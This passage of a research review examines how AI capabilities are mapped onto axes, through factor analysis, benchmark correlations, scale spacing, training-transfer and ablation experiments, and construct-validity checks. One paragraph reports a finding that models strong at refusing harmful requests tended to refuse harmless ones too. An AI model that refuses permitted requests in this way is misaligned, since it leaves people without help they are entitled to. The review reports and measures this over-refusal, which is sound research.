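Factor analysis can only find abilities in which the tested models differ. Suppose every model in a study needs English to answer the questions, and all of them understand it equally well. No English axis will appear, although every correct answer depended on English. Factor analysis also cannot find an ability that all the models lack. Once a few models acquire that ability, a later study may find a new axis because the collection of models has changed. Psychologists can mostly ignore this problem because human abilities change slowly, but the leading AI models change within months.

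*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) shows how much the collection of models matters by keeping the tests the same and changing the models. It measures the effective number of dimensions, which equals the number of tests if none of them correlate and 1 if all of them correlate perfectly. For two tests with correlation r, this number is 2/(1 + r²), which is 1.1 when r is 0.9 and 1.8 when r is 0.3. On a suite of 12 benchmarks, 295 models gave 2.11 effective dimensions, and keeping only the better half of the models raised this to 4.80. On a suite of six benchmarks, the same step raised it from 1.88 to 2.86.

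Part of this increase follows from the selection itself. Removing the weak models removes most of the differences in overall level, which had made the tests correlate. Random error then makes up more of the remaining variation, and the measure counts that error as extra dimensions. On a broader set of 31 benchmarks, the figure instead fell from 7.12 to 5.71 when Wang kept only the top models. Still, the estimated number of abilities language models have depends on whether the sample covers the whole field or only the models near the front of it.

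The ADeLe Team's remedy is to define the axes before testing anything, as it did with its 18 scales, so that a model's level stays the same when other models are added to the study. An ability that every model shares still has its own axis, and every model scores high on it. However, the axes then depend on the judgement of whoever wrote the guide.

The team doesn't think the choice of scales matters much. Comparing its scales with the OECD's different set, it writes that "the initial choice is not that relevant provided you build predictive models". Researchers can then keep the scales that help predict a given model's results and drop the rest. This is reassuring for forecasting, but it weakens the case for these 18 scales in particular. If many sets of axes predict about equally well, good predictions can't show which set is right. Rotation is again part of the cause. Any weighted sum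 of maths skill and verbal skill is also a weighted sum of general ability and lean towards maths, so a predictor that uses weighted sums will do exactly as well with either pair.

### Whether the general factor is model size

Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so a general factor might just measure model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested this with 4,395 public models and 19 subtasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and reasoning questions. In an ordinary factor analysis with five factors, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance explained by all five, had the largest loading on 15 of the 19 subtasks, and tracked the logarithm of the number of parameters with an R² of 0.474.

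Kearns then made two changes. One was to let model size influence the factors directly. The other was to replace each score, B, with

log[(B − c) / (1 − B)]

where c is the score that guessing would earn. These are log-odds with an allowance for guessing, and they again widen the gaps between high scores. On questions with four options, scores of 40%, 70% and 95% become −1.4, 0.4 and 2.6.

With both changes, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns interprets them as simple counting and parsing, sensitivity to meaning (such as spotting sarcasm), and keeping track of several steps. Each begins to rise at a larger model size than the one before. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an artifact of leaving out model size.

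Kearns's own results don't support that conclusion. Transforming the scores without including size was enough to break up the dominant factor, giving shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, and adding size barely changed them. Including size did give better results on two standard measures that balance fit against complexity, but worse results on measures of fit alone.

Other figures also suggest that size is only part of the explanation. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of the tendency to do well or badly across subtasks remained. Even a close link with size would not make a general ability unreal, just as height is a real property of children although it tracks their age.

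Kearns also ran a held-out test. For each subtask in turn, Kearns found the factors from the other 18, used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to learn how those factors relate to the missing subtask, and predicted the top 20%'s scores on it. The comparison methods used PCA on the raw scores, or model size alone. The table gives the average squared error in transformed units. Its last column excludes the temporal sequences subtask, in which models work out when during a day someone was free to go somewhere.

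| Method | All 19 subtasks | Without temporal sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Factors with size and transformed scores | 1.156 | 0.89 |
| PCA | 1.473 | 0.99 |
| Size alone | 3.561 | 2.35 |

Both sets of axes clearly beat size alone, which is further evidence that they capture more than size. The difference between them is much less certain. Kearns's method had the lower error on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but its improvement over PCA was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). A more sensitive subtask-by-subtask comparison gives a p of about 0.18, also not significant. About 70% of the total improvement comes from one subtask, temporal sequences. The methods also differ in three ways (factors or components, transformed or raw scores, size or no size), so even a clear win would not have shown which difference was responsible.

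### The spacing of the scale

The way the dominant factor broke up shows that a scale's spacing can change how many important axes the data seem to have. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that nobody knows the correct spacing for AI capability.

Temperature has an interval scale, on which one degree is the same amount of warming everywhere. People need a scale like that for capability to say that AI progress is speeding up, or that one release was a bigger step than another. The size of a step on Epoch's index depends on an S-shaped curve that the researchers chose by convention, and a straight line fits the scores equally well. On a typical benchmark, a rise from 50% to 88% is twice as large as a rise from 27% to 50% if they use the curve, but about 1.7 times as large if they use the straight line.

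METR's time horizons raise the same problem more sharply. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. The size of that advance depends on the scale applied to these measurements. If capability rises in step with minutes, the update was a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined, which Lewis finds hard to believe. If it rises in step with doublings, the update was worth 1.3 doublings, compared with 8.2 for going from one minute to 293.

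An index's general axis may also change direction over time. Lewis roughly estimates that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks. Many of these newer benchmarks test maths, coding or multi-step reasoning, so adding them to an index could tilt its general axis towards what newer models do best. This tilt might explain some of the acceleration that Epoch's index shows around 2024, but Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, since a real acceleration would fit it too.

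Better tests would solve only part of the problem. If every benchmark separated models equally sharply, each step on the scale would multiply the odds of a right answer by the same amount. That would make it an interval scale for answering test questions but not for mathematical ability, because someone with twice the odds of solving a problem isn't necessarily twice as good at maths.

Lewis's argument doesn't undermine forecasts, because a researcher who stretches the capability scale can adjust the curve that converts capability into scores so that every predicted score stays the same. Rankings along a single axis don't change either. But claims about the size of a gap, the speed of progress, or the number of axes require a justification for the spacing of the scale they use. The number of axes depends on spacing because factor analysis and PCA both treat the spacing of their input scores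 as meaningful.

### People and AI systems on four axes

The limits of a single axis are easier to see when the map includes people. Most people get nearly everything right on certain abstract visual puzzles and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions. Many AI models do poorly on the puzzles and well on the science questions. A single number for each test-taker can't place people above these models on one test and below them on the other.

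A 2026 extension of Epoch's index places AI models and human test-takers on four axes: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests). The test-takers are divided into nine groups, from average people to committees of experts. At the end of August 2026, leading models ranked higher than every human group on the science axis. On fluid intelligence, they probably ranked higher than average people but lower than the experts.

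These axes depend on two assumptions that the researchers had to add to the scores. Only 6% of the possible results exist, or about six per test-taker, and repeated runs of the statistical model on the same data produced different axes. One assumption was that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis, and a committee at least as good as its members. The other was that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. With both assumptions, all ten runs agreed on the axes, although four placed the human groups differently, mostly on the agentic axis.

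The model also allows only positive loadings, so having more of a skill never lowers a score. This rule would exclude the "lean towards maths" axis in the invented example, where reading and history have negative loadings. The rule makes sense if axes are supposed to be skills, but it comes from that idea rather than from the scores.

The assumptions improved predictions of scores that the researchers had left out, but they also mean that some positions rest on very little evidence. People seem to be ahead on the axis for older question-answering tests, but no leading model has taken the tests that define that axis most clearly. The leading models' positions there come from the assumption that new models improve and from their results on other tests.

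### Neurons as ready-made axes

The inside of a network may provide a principled choice of axes, because some of its axes can't be rotated freely. A neuron in an artificial network adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through a fixed curve, commonly one that replaces negative totals with zero. With that curve, two neurons with totals of 1 and −1 output 1 and 0. If we rotate this pair of totals counterclockwise by 45 degrees, apply the curve, and rotate the result back, the outputs are 1 and −1. The rotation changes what the network computes, whereas a rotation in factor analysis changes nothing observable. This makes the individual neurons special directions.

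Special directions make useful axes only if each one has a definite meaning. The standard view has been that a typical neuron mixes unrelated concepts, so its activation has no single meaning. For example, a neuron could serve one function in legal documents and an unrelated one in recipes. Interpreting a high activation would then require knowing what kind of text the network was processing. If most neurons instead had one main function, the neurons themselves could serve as axes, and nobody would have to choose them.

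Axes based on single neurons would not yet make a map of mind space. A language model has far too many neurons to chart, and a neuron in one network has no automatic counterpart in another. Researchers would have to match neurons that do the same job in different models, and a network built on other principles might have no match at all. Broad features of behaviour may also involve many neurons together. The Assistant Axis, for example, combines thousands of activations, and steering along it changed how models behaved. It uses activations from between layers, where single neurons have no special status because an engineer could rotate the activations and adjust the weights on both sides to match without changing the network's answers.

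### Criteria that conflict

A set of axes has a better claim to be principled if it reappears in a different collection of models, if it predicts results that weren't used to choose it, if someone can move a system along one axis without moving it along the others, or if it matches something inside the system. No set of axes so far meets all four conditions, and meeting one can make another harder to meet.

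Maimon and colleagues compared factor analysis with PCA. The PCA axes changed little when some tasks or models were removed, but they predicted results for new models and tasks less well than the factors did. PCA was stable partly because it spreads each axis thinly over many tests, so no one test matters much. The factors were fairly stable too, turning by less than 14 degrees when the researchers removed 30% of the models at random. But random removal leaves a mix of old and new models, so it doesn't test whether factors built from older models fit newer ones. When the researchers built the factors from 48 earlier models and used them to reconstruct the scores of newer ones, the error was 0.32 to 0.42, compared with 0.10 for the earlier models. The researchers take this to mean that the newer models have moved within the same space, but it could equally mean that they differ in ways the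 eight axes leave out.

Choosing axes by how well they predict can also favour an axis that nobody would call an ability. Maimon and colleagues compared their factors with rankings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. For the 13 models in both datasets, the average of the eight factor scores correlated with the Arena ranking at 0.73. The correlation was about 0.86 for a plain average of the task scores and about 0.97 for a single benchmark of questions that require combining several facts. With 44 tests and 13 models, one test may correlate very highly by luck. Even if the result holds up, being good at such questions is probably not what makes people like a chatbot's answers.

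Factor analysis may also merge abilities that a developer could separate. If every developer trains on maths and code together, scores for the two will rise together and factor analysis will produce one axis. A developer who left out the maths might find that coding barely got worse. Burnell and colleagues' data give weak evidence of such a separation. Models with instruction tuning, which is post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions, tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). But the tuned models also differed in other ways, such as who built them. Comparing tuned and untuned copies of the same model would be a fairer test.

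We can use experiments of this kind, but not test scores alone, to choose between rotations. Suppose that adding maths text to a model's training raises its algebra score by 0.8 units, coding by 0.7, reading by 0.3 and history by 0.2. These increases match the loadings on maths skill in the invented example, so the added text moves the model along that axis without changing its verbal skill. On the other pair of axes, it moves the model along both. We therefore have a good reason to prefer maths skill and verbal skill as the axes.

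Now suppose that making the model larger raises all four scores by 0.71. This moves the model along only the general ability axis in the second pair, but along both axes in the first. Each experiment supports a different rotation, and neither rotation is wrong. A developer deciding whether to buy more maths text should use the first pair of axes, and one deciding whether to train a larger model should use the second.

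## What would confirm or refute a map

A map can summarise test scores accurately without explaining them. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, compare a set of thermometers with an economic index. If readings from thermometers in several places rise and fall together, temperature is the cause. An economic index summarises numbers that also tend to move together, but it doesn't cause them. The general axis on a map of AI abilities could be a cause, like temperature, or only a summary, like the index.

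### Deep and contingent worlds

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Epoch AI, 2025), Greg Burnham ran PCA on the scores behind Epoch's capability index. The first component accounted for about half of the variation. He calls it general capability because its weights on the main benchmarks were all positive and of similar size. The second component was only slightly larger than the components that random data of the same shape would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at tasks that need a series of actions and bad at vision and very hard maths. He nicknamed it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

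Burnham describes two worlds that would produce roughly the same scores, with a large first component in both. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so raising it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. He takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not turned out exceptional at advanced maths.

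Correlations between pairs of benchmarks are ambiguous in the same way. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73, so most benchmarks put models in much the same order. The median is 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. High correlations across categories could come from a single ability or from developers improving everything each year. Some benchmarks also cover models from 2019 to 2025, which almost any test would put in a similar order.

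Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect of time by fitting a straight line to scores against release date, for 19 models and five benchmarks, and keeping only how far each model was above or below it. The first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71. Steady progress therefore accounts for only part of the pattern. But a model with a bigger training budget than its contemporaries might be above the line on every benchmark in either world.

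Burnham suggests testing models on unusual tasks that their training did not cover, to see whether the results still follow general capability. The results should follow it in the deep world but not in the contingent one. This test is difficult for outsiders, who don't know what the training data contained and so can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model.

### Correlated abilities without a common cause

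Abilities could also rise together because they help one another. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, by van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, proposed this explanation for human intelligence in 2006 and called it mutualism. The paper compares the mind to a lake. If lakes with cleaner water also tend to have more plants and a wider range of animals, factor analysis would find a general factor of lake quality. But a biologist could explain the pattern without that factor, by how the water, plants and animals affect one another.

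In their model, each ability grows according to

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

where xᵢ is the level of ability i, aᵢ is how fast it grows, Kᵢ is the level it would reach alone, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps it. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Suppose an AI system has three abilities, maths, coding and writing, and each raises each of the others by 0.2 times its own level. If each would reach 30 alone, each ends at 50, because 30 + 0.2 × (50 + 50) = 50. If extra maths training then raises the level maths would reach alone from 30 to 39, maths ends at 60, and coding and writing end at 52.5 each.

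Increasing one ability's own resources thus raises that ability four times as much as each of the others (10 against 2.5). Across many systems whose resources for the three abilities vary independently and equally, the variance of maths is proportional to 4² + 1² + 1² = 18, and the covariance of maths and coding is proportional to 4 × 1 + 1 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 9. Their correlation is therefore 9/18, or 0.5, as it is for the other two pairs.

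A factor model with one general ability and a loading of 0.71 on each test also gives correlations of 0.5, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. In both cases, PCA would give a first component that has equal weights and explains 67% of the variation. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that the two models imply the same covariances when all interactions are equal and all loadings are equal. More scores of the same kind could never distinguish the two models.

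An intervention could. The table shows what should happen if extra training raises maths by 10 points.

| Explanation of the correlations | Maths | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general ability, which the training raises | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Separate abilities that developers improve side by side | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Abilities that help one another | +10 | +2.5 | +2.5 |

One such result would not settle everything, because training that raised general ability a little and a separate maths skill a lot could also produce the last row. Timing provides a further test, since mutualism predicts that a high level of one ability speeds up later growth in another. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit et al., 2017) reports on people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart.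 People with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and people who reasoned better gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism fitted these changes better than a general factor did. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) replicated the finding in 227 children aged six to eight. Good schools could still produce this pattern by improving the two abilities at different times. Researchers can rule out that kind of explanation more easily with AI, because they can train two copies of a model that differ only in how much maths they get.

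### Training one skill and testing the others

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took copies of a small Qwen model that had only been pretrained and trained each with reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems of a single kind. The logic problems were about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. The table gives the gain on each test in percentage points.

| Trained on | Maths test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
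|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +26 | +9 | +9 | +4 |
| Science | +21 | +27 | +4 | +2 |
| Logic | +24 | +13 | +77 | +3 |
| Puzzles | +18 | +19 | +13 | +27 |

The maths column looks like the deep world, because training on anything helped almost as much as training on maths, while the puzzle column looks like the contingent world. Yang and colleagues suggest that pretraining had included a lot of maths but few puzzles, so any practice at reasoning brought out the model's maths ability. Some of the maths gain could also come from learning to format answers as expected. Training another copy with rewards for format alone would show how much.

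These results are a problem for any map that predicts transfer from the distance between skills. Distance is the same in both directions, but logic training raised maths scores 94% as much as maths training did, while maths training raised logic scores only 12% as much as logic training did. This asymmetry is compatible with a single general factor if maths depends on it heavily and logic only slightly. But a single factor also predicts that if one kind of training helps more than another on one unrelated test, it should help more on all of them. Logic training helped more than puzzle training on the maths test but less on the science test. The differences are only 5 or 6 points in one small model, so this is weak evidence against a single factor.

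The order of training mattered too. A copy trained on maths and then science scored 83% on maths and 41% on science. A copy trained on the same problems in reverse order scored 78% and 25%. A map that measures distance by shared training data would put these two models at the same point.

The method of training can matter even more than the subject. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two copies of a larger Qwen model on the same maths questions. One learned to imitate another model's worked solutions, and the other received a reward for each correct answer. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind.

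| Model | Maths | Other reasoning | Tasks that need little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 28% | 30% | 46% |
| After imitating solutions | 50% | 45% | 21% |
| After rewards for correct answers | 54% | 51% | 53% |

Both methods improved maths by similar amounts, but they had opposite effects on tasks such as answering questions in a conversation. The copy trained by imitation also improved on other reasoning, but almost entirely because its score on one planning test rose from 11% to 69%. Without that test, its average rose only from 37% to 38%, while the average of the copy that learned from rewards still rose to 46%.

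*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry. Reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with another model scoring the answers, improved maths almost as much as training on maths. Training with automatically checked answers improved open-ended tasks only up to a point. The prediction that "better maths will improve everything else" is therefore too vague to test unless it specifies the training method.

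### Damaging part of a model

Researchers can also start from a finished model and disable part of it. Han, Andreas and colleagues did this with 46 tasks in six models in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026). They divided the tasks into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, because a different network in the human brain supports each. For each task they used pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and estimated which neurons contributed most to the difference. They then replaced the activations of the top 0.1% of neurons for one task with values from the other version of the problem, and tested the model on all the other tasks.

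Disabling the neurons for one task reduced accuracy by an average of 25.9% on tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. For language tasks, the reductions were 20.4% on other language tasks and less than 0.5% on the rest. The absolute difference was smallest for social reasoning, where accuracy fell by 7.9% within the domain and 2.0% outside it. The four domains came from brain research, so this was a real test of a classification. Clustering the tasks only by the neurons they shared produced nearly the same four groups.

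The result counts against the simplest version of the deep world, in which the same machinery does everything. But the method is best at finding what differs between two problems, so it could miss a general ability. A model would use such an ability in much the same way for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and comparing the two would cancel it out.

In *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance*, Luan, Xu and Xu (2026) used a less selective kind of damage. Each layer of a network amplifies some patterns of activity more than others. They increased or reduced those differences throughout five models, then measured the change in score on 118 tasks. Reducing the differences by 15% raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 32% to 55% on school maths problems that it had to answer without showing its working, but lowered its average on MMLU-Pro, the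 test of academic subjects, from 45% to 32%. If both scores depended only on a single general ability, they would have moved in the same direction.

Luan and colleagues then tried to describe the changes with three axes: factual knowledge, language understanding and deductive reasoning. Another AI model had rated how much each task depended on each axis. The three axes accounted for 82% of the variation in score changes within MMLU-Pro but only 26% across all 118 tasks. This result would refute any claim that the three axes were a complete map of the damage's effects.

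A failed intervention is harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues changed how models behaved by steering them, but steering along another direction might do nothing even if that direction represents the intended property. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) separates the immediate effect of steering into how much causal influence the direction has, how responsive the concept is, and how well the two line up. Researchers would need to check all three before concluding that an axis is wrong.

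Researchers can't deliberately damage people's brains, so they need another way to test maps that include people. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) describes one for patients with language disorders after brain damage. Researchers identify a component that a model lacks, predict which of the model's errors should match the patients' and which shouldn't, and compare them. This works best when the model lacks one identifiable component, and less well when it differs from the brain in many ways at once.

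### Checking behaviour against internals

All these tests depend on researchers having measured the property they meant to measure. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a check called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Researchers measure at least two properties, each by at least two methods. Measurements of the same property should agree even when the methods differ, and measurements of different properties should agree less, even when the method is the same. Kearns calls these two requirements the core of construct validity.

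Suppose researchers have 100 versions of one model, each with slightly different post-training, and want to know whether caution and deference to users are separate axes. They have people rate each version's answers for both traits, and they also measure each version's position along two directions in its activations, one for each trait. The activations are comparable because all the versions come from one model. The correlations below are invented.

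| Pair of measurements | Axes supported | Axes refuted |
|---|---|---|
| Caution in behaviour and in activations | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Deference in behaviour and in activations | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Caution and deference, both in behaviour | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Caution and deference, both in activations | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Caution in behaviour, deference in activations | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Deference in behaviour, caution in activations | 0.10 | 0.20 |

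In the first column of figures, measurements of the same property by different methods correlate at 0.63 on average, and measurements of different properties by the same method at 0.28. A version that people rate as cautious also tends to look cautious when its internals are measured. In the second column, the averages are 0.18 and 0.68. The two measures of caution agree no better than a measure of caution and a measure of deference, so what the axes show depends mainly on the measurement method. If every correlation were about 0.7, the two methods would agree, but caution and deference would be a single axis.

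Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this logic to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, eight of which they later excluded. For abilities, the result was close to the pattern with high correlations everywhere. Reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with one another. For bias, the result was closer to the refuted column. A benchmark's gender-bias scores agreed better with its own racial-bias scores than with another benchmark's gender-bias scores.

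In their comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the scoring method also mattered more than the subject. Whether two benchmarks used the same format predicted their correlation about twice as strongly as whether they were said to measure the same thing. Benchmarks in which an AI judge scored free-form answers formed a separate group.

One bias test, BBQ, correlated better with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. In a typical question, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly.

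Desai and colleagues count refusal and over-refusal as a success because the two need separate scores. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly at accepting harmless ones. A single axis from permissive to cautious would also produce this pattern. The statistical model with one shared score could not represent an inverse relation, so its poor performance doesn't show that there are two axes.

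They also note that a dominant general ability could hide differences between reasoning and knowledge, and suggest removing it first. But removing it can itself make the remaining correlations negative. After removing the first component, Krakauer found an average correlation of −0.24 between the five benchmarks and took the mostly negative correlations as a sign of specialised groups beneath the general factor. With five benchmarks of nearly equal weight, removing the component is almost the same as subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, which forces the average correlation to about −1/4 whatever the models are like. Only the pattern of which pairs stay positive can be evidence of groups.

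The methods also have to be independent of each other. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) tried to place language models in mind space by whether reading and writing are separate in them, as they partly are in the human brain. A model passed the reading test if it gave the right word a higher probability than a wrong one, and it passed the writing test if it produced the right word. A model produces the word it gives the highest probability, so any model that passes the writing test must also pass the reading test. Both scores also depend on the probability of the right word, so they were bound to correlate. Saldaña Ulloa withdrew the claim that the correlation showed a link between the two abilities.

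Contreras made a multitrait-multimethod table for the 25 models described earlier, comparing their self-ratings with their answers to a Big Five questionnaire. Both methods are questionnaires, so agreement between them could come from how the models tend to answer questionnaires. Human ratings of the models' ordinary answers were a more independent check, and they barely matched the self-descriptions.

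### A test that a map could fail

A fair test starts with publishing the axes and the rules for placing a system on them before anyone collects new results. The rules should be precise enough for two people to put the same system in nearly the same place. The prediction should also be a number or a ranking, since almost any result can fit "AI will be strange".

They should then hold out whole families of models, because models derived from the same original resemble each other. Margins of error should also account for this resemblance. Desai and colleagues resampled families instead of single models, so that ten versions of one model didn't count as ten independent results.

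The map's predictions have to beat predictions from size, release date and developer combined. Developer is included because an axis such as Claudiness may add no information beyond which company made the model. For models whose size is secret, an estimate of training compute can take the place of size.

Finally, researchers testing a map should say what would count as failure. Suppose they hold out 12 families and count how often the map's error is smaller than the baseline's. If the two were equally good, the map would win on 10 or more families only about 2% of the time, so they could declare fewer than 10 wins a failure. This rule is strict, since a map that wins on 70% of families in general would pass only about a quarter of the time. Nine wins would therefore be too few to show that the map is better, while two wins would be good evidence that the baseline is better.

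That tests whether a map can forecast. If the map is also meant to explain, it should predict the effect of an intervention, including which abilities should stay the same. The table applies these rules to four of the maps, with a baseline suited to each prediction.

| Map | What to fix first | Prediction to test | What to beat | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanahan's drawn chart | A scoring guide for human-likeness, used by independent raters | More human-like systems make more human-like errors on new tasks | Size, release date and developer | Raters disagree about positions, or the positions predict no better |
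| Solé and colleagues' morphospace | A measure of agency that doesn't change when someone makes a backup | A named gap stays empty until a named constraint goes | The assumption that new systems resemble old ones | A system fills the gap while the constraint remains |
| ADeLe's ability profile | The 18 scales and the formula | Scores of held-out families on a new benchmark | One difficulty rating plus size, release date and developer | The profile's errors are as large as the baseline's |
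| Lu and colleagues' persona space | The axis, the layer and the instructions | Position early in a conversation predicts harmful answers later | A prediction from the text of the conversation | Position adds nothing to the text |

The first row applies only if someone uses the chart to make forecasts, which Shanahan doesn't do. Model size and release date are the wrong baseline for persona space because all the points belong to one model.

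After a failed prediction, researchers can revise a map by adding an axis or changing a definition, as Luan and colleagues might do to account for more of their 118 tasks. To test the revised map, they would then have to predict the effect of a different kind of damage, or of the same damage in a new family of models, because a map with enough axes can fit any set of results they have already seen.
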